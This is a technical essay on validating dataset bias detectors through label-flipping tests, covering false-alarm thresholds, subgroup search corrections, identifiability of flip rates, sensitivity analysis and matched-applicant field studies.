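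In the previous table, lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 with 200 people per group catches 39 more biased datasets but causes 240 more false alarms. The lower threshold is therefore better only if missing a biased dataset is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. With 1,000 people per group, the same change catches about 65 more biased datasets and causes 20 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile even if a miss is only a third as bad as a false alarm.

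If an alarm leads to a review of a small sample of labels, rather than directly to a new lending policy, most false alarms do little harm, so the detector can use a low threshold. A low threshold is harder to justify where nobody can check the labels.

### Testing many subgroups

*FairTest* cites Berkeley's 1973 admissions, where women seemed to do worse overall but individual departments showed either no bias or a bias toward women. It therefore makes sense to search subgroups, but each comparison is another chance for a false alarm.

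If a detector makes m independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in fair data is 1 − 0.95^m. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which means testing each comparison at the 5%/m level. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%, even if the subgroups overlap, but makes weak bias harder to find. The table assumes a base rate of 40% and 1,000 people on each side of every comparison.

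| Comparisons | Chance of a false alarm, uncorrected | Smallest detectable flip rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 78 | 98% | 0.23 |
| 16 million | 100% | 0.37 |

The *KAISEN* benchmark has 78 patient groups, and bias scan had roughly 16 million subgroups available in its synthetic tests. Correcting for that many comparisons raises the required flip rate surprisingly little. Subgroup size is a bigger problem, because real subgroups rarely have 1,000 people. With 100 on each side, even a single comparison needs a flip rate of nearly 0.5, and 78 comparisons need more than 0.7.

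Making fewer comparisons can ease the tradeoff between false alarms and missed bias. The tree search in *FairTest* finds strongly affected subgroups while examining up to eight times fewer candidates than earlier methods that didn't use the size of the disparity to guide their search.

Another option is to accept some false alarms among many correct ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. It uses each subgroup's p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one in fair data. The procedure ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 5% × its rank / m, and flags that subgroup and every subgroup with a smaller p-value. With 78 subgroups, the limit is 0.0006 for the smallest p-value, as under Bonferroni, but 0.0064 for the tenth. This suits an auditor who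 will investigate each flagged subgroup better than one who has to decide whether the dataset has any bias at all.

When subgroups overlap heavily, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. Bias scan avoids this by comparing its highest score with the highest scores from simulated unbiased data. One of Zhang and Neill's findings shows how much difference it makes to allow for the search. In the COMPAS data, their scan picked out 202 women charged with misdemeanours whose risk scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. The model predicted that 38% would reoffend, but only 21% did. In a group chosen in advance, a gap of that size, about five standard errors, would occur by chance less than one time in a million, but after allowing for the search, the p-value was 0.035.

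This was also their second search. After the first showed that the model misjudged people with no prior offences or with more than five, they adjusted the model and scanned again. Each search can raise a false alarm, so an auditor who runs several needs a correction that covers them all.

A search also overestimates the bias in the subgroups it finds, because it favours subgroups where chance adds to the real bias. When Zhang and Neill held out half the data in several datasets, the subgroups they had found still showed bias in the same direction in the held-out half, but less of it. An auditor should therefore estimate the size of the bias from data that the search didn't use.

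In a flipping test, the tester should calculate the false alarm rate for the whole search, counting a clean trial as a false alarm if *any* subgroup triggers an alarm.

### Choosing the threshold on separate data

Many measures have no formula for their false alarm rate. Ceccon and colleagues' label-bias measure, for example, came without a threshold. The tester can set one by experiment:

1. Run the detector on many samples with no injected bias.
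2. Set the threshold at the value that only 5% of those readings exceed.
3. Fix the threshold, then measure both error rates on new samples, some clean and some corrupted.

Step 3 needs new samples because a threshold usually looks better on the data used to set it. Suppose a tester runs 20 clean trials and sets the threshold just above the highest reading. The false alarm rate in those trials is 0%, but on new samples it will average almost 5%, and there's a 12% chance that the real rate is above 10%. Picking the threshold that best separates the clean trials from the corrupted ones has the same problem, and also makes the detection rate look too high.

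Running more clean trials makes the false alarm rate more predictable, but only for datasets like those the tester used. With 200 clean trials, the real rate on such datasets will usually be within about three points of the intended 5%. For 1,000 people per group and a base rate of 40%, the threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate is t = 0.043. The same threshold gives a false alarm rate of 38% on a dataset with 200 people per group.

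A tester should therefore publish a rule for calculating the threshold, such as 1.96 standard errors, rather than a single number. If no formula exists, users can set a threshold by shuffling group membership in their own data many times, although the earlier warning about groups with different spreads still applies.

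## Why might a detector that passes still miss real bias?

In a label-flipping test, the tester chooses the pattern of the bias and usually makes sure that the groups don't differ in any other way. An auditor working with real records controls neither. A detector can therefore pass because the test happened to suit it, then miss bias that follows another pattern or isn't in the labels at all. It can also mistake a legitimate difference between groups for bias.

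### Finding what the tester put there

Flipping a share f of group B's positive labels changes the statistical parity difference on the labels by −fp, whatever else is in the data. A detector that compares this difference with a threshold necessarily responds to the flips, and the formulas in the previous section give its detection rate without any trials. Trials can still expose a coding mistake, such as a reversed sign, but they provide very little evidence of how the detector would perform on a real lender's records.

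More complicated detectors can hide the same circularity. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, repeats a warning about developers "making up the data to suit the algorithm". A developer may build the same belief about how discrimination works into both the method and the simulated data, and the test then can't reveal that the belief is wrong.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 borrowers in group B repaid, and a loan officer who favours friends within the group marks 100 repayers as defaulters and 100 defaulters as repayers. A quarter of the repayers have lost their positive labels, but the group's label rate is still 40%, so a parity detector that examines labels can't detect the change. Conditional Bias Scan likewise did best when the injection altered the quantity it examines. The obvious remedy is to test a detector with injections it wasn't designed around, preferably chosen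 by someone other than its developer.

The results of a test can depend on which labels are flipped. In *Label Bias, Label Shift*, Brown and Dai (2020) trained models with several fairness remedies on synthetic data, using two patterns of flips. One pattern changed only B's positive labels to negative, and the other also changed A's negative labels to positive at the same rate. Most combinations of remedy and metric held up well under both. But with one remedy, the two patterns led to very different models, while the flip rate made little difference. With another, models that were fair by the true labels could look unfair when the test labels contained flips in both groups. A tester who flipped only B's labels would have missed both problems.

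Circularity is less of a worry for detectors that examine a model's predictions, because flipping labels affects predictions only through training. As the Folktables results showed, this effect may be small.

### Biased and honest records can look the same

In an earlier example, 40% of A and 30% of B had "repaid" labels, either because a quarter of B's repaid loans had the wrong label or because B really did repay less often. In fact, B's true rate, p, could be anything that satisfies p(1 − f) = 0.30:

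| B's true repayment rate | Flip rate that produces a label rate of 30% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0 |
| 35% | 0.14 |
| 40% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.40 |

In the last row, B's borrowers are more reliable than A's. A detector that uses only labels and groups has to return the same result in all four cases.

Most label-flipping tests avoid this problem by starting with equal base rates, which Brown and Dai call a key assumption in most work on label bias at the time.

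A tester can check how much a detector depends on the assumption of equal true rates by adding a second control, a dataset with accurate labels in which group B's rate really is lower. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the parity difference exceeds 0.05 in either direction, and each group has 1,000 people. Its false alarm rate is about 2% when both groups have a true rate of 40%. When the true rates are 40% and 30%, its false alarm rate is about 99%, exactly the same as its detection rate when flipped labels produce those rates. Hinnefeld and Mammo had this problem when every metric registered bias in their unaltered data with unequal base rates.

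### When features reveal the flips

People's features can sometimes distinguish between the two explanations. The next table divides 100 borrowers in each group by credit history and shows how many have a "repaid" label.

| | Excellent history | Mixed history | Poor history | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 of 20 | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 100 |
| Group B, random flips | 15 of 20 | 15 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 30 of 100 |
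| Group B, harsher cut-off | 20 of 20 | 10 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 30 of 100 |
| Group B, honest labels | 15 of 15 | 15 of 30 | 0 of 55 | 30 of 100 |

Random flips leave a visible mark, because they reduce everyone's chance of a positive label in B by the same proportion:

chance of a positive label = (1 − f) × true chance

If a fraction f of positive labels is flipped to negative at random, each person's chance of a positive label is their true chance multiplied by 1 − f. Elkan and Noto (2008) proved this in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* for incomplete databases, such as a catalogue of proteins in which a missing entry may only mean that nobody has checked. Since the true chance can't exceed 100%, nobody's chance of a positive label can exceed 1 − f. At f = 0.25 the limit is 75%, however good the person's credit history. In one simulation, they kept the labels of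 20% of the positive examples, which corresponds to a flip rate of 0.80. Their estimate of the share kept implies a flip rate of 0.81.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, extended the idea to flips in both directions. If the flips don't depend on features, then

share of positives flipped = 1 − highest chance of a positive label

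share of negatives flipped = lowest chance of a positive label

true base rate = (observed base rate − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For group B with random flips, the highest chance is 0.75 and the lowest is 0, which gives the correct flip rate of 0.25 and the correct true base rate of 0.30/0.75 = 0.40. In practice, the highest prediction may be an outlier, so Menon and colleagues suggest using the 99th percentile instead. They also warn against simple models, which can predict chances close to 100% even when the labels don't support them.

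But these formulas work only if some people are certain to be positive and, for flips in the other direction, some are certain to be negative. If B's borrowers with excellent histories repay only 75% of the time, then every label is correct and the method still estimates a flip rate of 0.25. Any flip rate f from 0 to 0.25 fits B's records, because dividing the observed chances by 1 − f never gives a true chance above 100%, and the method picks the largest. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) prove more generally, in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, that without further conditions several combinations of noise and true data fit the same records. Their conditions select the combination with the most noise. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) similarly relies on "anchor points", cases whose true class is certain,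 and offers no guarantee without them.

Comparing B with group A can remove the need for certainty. Among the earlier lender's strong applicants, 85% repay, and flipping 20% of B's positive labels leaves 68% of B's strong applicants with a "repaid" label. Menon and colleagues' formula would give flip rates of 0.32 for B and 0.15 for A, although nobody flipped A's labels. Dividing 68% by 85% gives 0.8, the share of B's positive labels left unflipped, so the flip rate is correctly estimated as 0.2. This comparison assumes that strong applicants in both groups are equally likely to repay, which is one definition of a fair world, but an auditor can't take it for granted.

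Harsher cut-offs are even harder to detect. In the table, B's excellent borrowers all keep their labels, and the flips affect only people with mixed histories. The highest chance is still 100%, so the method detects no flips even though a quarter of B's positive labels are gone. The same records could arise without any flips if B's borrowers with mixed histories repaid 25% of the time. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* calls this problem, in which the remaining positives aren't a random sample, "particularly challenging".

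More labels per person can help. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, reproduces a proof that at least three informative labels per case are needed to identify error rates that depend on features. The labels' errors must also be independent. Three loan officers with the same prejudice against B would make the same mistakes, and their agreement would look like evidence that their labels were correct.

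### Artificial flips and human bias

Lenders objects that artificial label flips often depend only on a person's group, whereas real prejudice also depends on other traits. She and Calders tried to fix this by building a student dataset that pairs real exam results with biased human predictions.

The researchers started with 428 girls and 428 boys from an existing dataset about Portuguese high-school students. They treated the exam results as fair with respect to sex because every student could take the exam, teachers usually mark with fixed criteria, and the girls' pass rate was only 3.5 percentage points higher. Some participants first saw example students or statistics suggesting that boys do worse at school. Participants then saw eight students at a time, with eight traits for each, and ranked the students and predicted their grades.

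Two methods turn these predictions into labels. One uses the predicted grade, with 10 out of 20 as the pass mark. The other labels the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight as failing and the two highest as passing, and keeps the real results for the other four. The percentages below follow from the counts Lenders reports.

| Source of labels | Group | Real passes marked "fail" | Real fails marked "pass" | Labelled as passing |
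|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted grade | Girls | 12% | 84% | 88% |
| Predicted grade | Boys | 23% | 54% | 73% |
| Ranking | Girls | 15% | 25% | 76% |
| Ranking | Boys | 30% | 9% | 58% |

These errors are messier than those from any one-sided injection, because both groups have errors in both directions. More than half of the boys who actually failed were predicted to pass. The disparate impact ratio is 0.83 for the predicted grades and 0.77 for the rankings, so a detector that applies the four-fifths rule would flag only the rankings, although both sets come from the same participants.

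The formula for one-sided flips also overestimates how much the gap grows in the ranking labels. Boys have a flip rate of 0.30 and a true pass rate of 81%, so the formula gives an increase of about 0.25. The actual increase is 0.14, mainly because some girls lost their passes too.

The errors were concentrated among students who fit a stereotype. Those who studied for less than two hours made up 32% of the dataset but 59% of the real passes marked "fail" in the ranking labels. Among the heaviest drinkers, girls were wrongly marked as failing slightly more often than boys (37% against 34%), but far more boys were heavy drinkers. Some of the bias against boys therefore came from assumptions about behaviour more common among boys. A detector that compared boys and girls with similar habits could miss this part of the bias.

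The dataset's participants came from social media and survey-exchange websites, and their predictions had no consequences for the students. The researchers also encouraged some of the bias. The dataset is good evidence about the shape of individual stereotypes, but weaker evidence about how schools or employers behave.

A test that flips labels independently can overstate a detector's reliability when one person labels hundreds of others, as can happen in an institution. Suppose ten managers at a company each rate 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and 40% of each group deserve a good rating. If every manager flips 20% of B's good ratings, a detector with a threshold of 0.05 finds the bias about 92% of the time. If each manager instead has a 50% chance of being biased, and biased managers flip 40%, the average flip rate is the same, but the detection rate falls to about 82% because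 some companies will by chance have only two or three biased managers.

How much realism matters probably depends on the purpose of the test. *LARP* (2025), a study of how to filter bad data before training, replaced its random label errors with real mistakes made by people sorting photographs into ten categories. About 17% of those labels were wrong, in a more complex pattern than random noise, but the results were similar. That's reassuring for data filtering, but the photographs had no protected groups, so we can learn little from this test about errors that affect one group more than another.

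Other researchers now measure how realistic artificial labels are. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) compares artificial labels with the range of answers people gave for the same images. It uses *total variation distance*, which for two possible labels is the difference between how often people and the artificial process choose one of them. If 80% of people call an image a cat and the artificial process does so 95% of the time, the distance is 0.15. A bias tester could make the same comparison separately for each group. *FNBench* (2025), a benchmark for training across many separate datasets, tests artificial, human and systematic errors separately, so a method's poor result on one type is visible even if it does well on another.

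Human labels can't fully replace simulation, because someone still has to decide which labels are correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) therefore uses both. In its simulation, the true labels are known, and the coders' errors are uneven and tend to occur together on hard items. It then uses real Wikipedia comments labelled by crowdworkers, and a reference panel's judgement stands in for the truth. A bias detector that did well in both settings would be more convincing than one that passed only one test.

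### Bias outside the labels

A detector can also miss bias when the labels are correct but the problem is in who the data includes. Suppose the lender has repayment records only for people it approved, and it approved the strong and borderline applicants in A but only the strong ones in B. At the earlier repayment rates, 80% of A's borrowers and 85% of B's repaid. B appears to be doing better, even though the lender unfairly refused B's borderline applicants. A detector that compares label rates won't find this selection bias, however well it does with flipped labels.

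Features can be biased too. If the lender records incomes in B as 10% lower than they are, a model may underestimate B's applicants even if every label is correct. With intersecting groups, two biases can cancel out. If the positive rate is 40% for Black women and white men but 60% for Black men and white women, and the four groups are the same size, comparing by race alone or by sex alone shows no gap.

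Testers can answer much of this objection by injecting bias in more ways. Legast and colleagues removed people from the data in three ways to imitate selection bias, and Boxer and colleagues injected bias into random subgroups. Legast and colleagues also call for research on combinations of biases, which real data are likely to contain.

Flipping labels cannot reveal that the lender or hospital chose the wrong outcome to predict, because a flipped label is an error in recording the chosen outcome. Arrest records can be accurate and still be a biased measure of crime. As Fogliato and colleagues note, surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

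### How much label bias would overturn the finding?

Sensitivity analysis starts with an auditor's actual finding and calculates how much label bias would change it. This avoids having to know how much bias there is. With label rates of 40% and 30%, the true ratio between the groups is

0.75 / (1 − f)

if the only errors are missing positive labels in B. The true ratio reaches 0.8 at f = 0.06 and 1 at f = 0.25. Someone who argues that B really does repay less often must therefore believe that fewer than a quarter of B's repayments are missing from the records.

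Fogliato and colleagues applied this approach to *calibration*, which requires that people with the same risk score have the same chance of reoffending, whatever their race. The COMPAS tool passes a standard test of calibration when the outcome is rearrest. The researchers calculated that as few as 20 uncaught white reoffenders would change that result if they all had a score of 8 out of 10. When the researchers limited how much these hidden cases could cluster, it took 30.

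They found the reverse in Pennsylvania, where a tool they built from sentencing records seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. That finding could disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested. Those 1,001 people would be about 7% of all white reoffenders. A small difference in the chance of arrest could therefore explain the apparent bias.

These calculations use the auditor's own data, so they can show that a particular verdict is fragile. An injection test gives only an average detection rate over datasets the tester made. But the range of possible answers can be too wide to be useful. COMPAS had an AUC of 0.69 for white defendants. If 12% of them had reoffended without being caught, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51, little better than guessing, to 0.84. Narrowing the range requires assumptions about who escapes arrest, which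 the records can't confirm.

*Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) argues for injecting noise directly instead of assuming how much there is. That makes sense for comparing correction methods, but it can't replace sensitivity analysis for an auditor with one real dataset, because adding errors doesn't reveal how many were already there.

*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* applies the same idea to one person at a time by searching for training labels that influence that person's prediction. Finding such labels shows that the prediction depends on them but not that they are wrong, so somebody still has to check them.

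### Checking against a second outcome

A better measure of what a label is meant to represent can show that the label was badly chosen. The best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined an algorithm that helped to choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a detector that compared predictions with the recorded label would have found little bias.

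The researchers also had data on patients' health, which showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is direct evidence of bias that already existed, which a tester can't get by adding bias to other data. It can also help a tester validate a detector by running it with the original label and checking the result against the second outcome. Lenders and Calders' exam results allow a similar check on a smaller scale.

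A second outcome helps only if it is a better measure than the first. Medical records may understate illness among people who rarely see a doctor, and people may not admit to crimes in a survey. If both measures understate the same group's needs or merits, their agreement would be falsely reassuring. Often there is no second outcome, as with rejected job applicants.

### Sending matched applicants

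Field tests with matched applicants don't require knowing what outcome anyone deserved. Researchers send employers or lenders applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names assigned at random. Résumés with typically white names got about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Because the names were random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

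Lenders and Calders used the same method in their pilot study. Participants predicted grades for eight student profiles, and the researchers swapped the sex on the profiles for some participants. Participants predicted lower grades for some profiles when the student was listed as a boy. The bias depended on the rest of the profile, which is further evidence against relying only on random flips.

A field test can show that group membership caused real decision-makers to treat people differently, without a fair baseline or an assumed flip rate. But it usually covers only one stage of a decision. Callbacks, for example, don't show who would have been hired or promoted. The test also can't identify which labels in an employer's old records are wrong, because its applicants were invented.

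A tester could run a detector on the hiring records of employers that have been through a field test. If the detector flagged bias no more often at employers with large callback gaps than at those with small ones, good results on flipped labels would be little evidence that it can find real bias. The comparison would need many applications to each employer, because a gap measured from a handful of callbacks is mostly due to chance.
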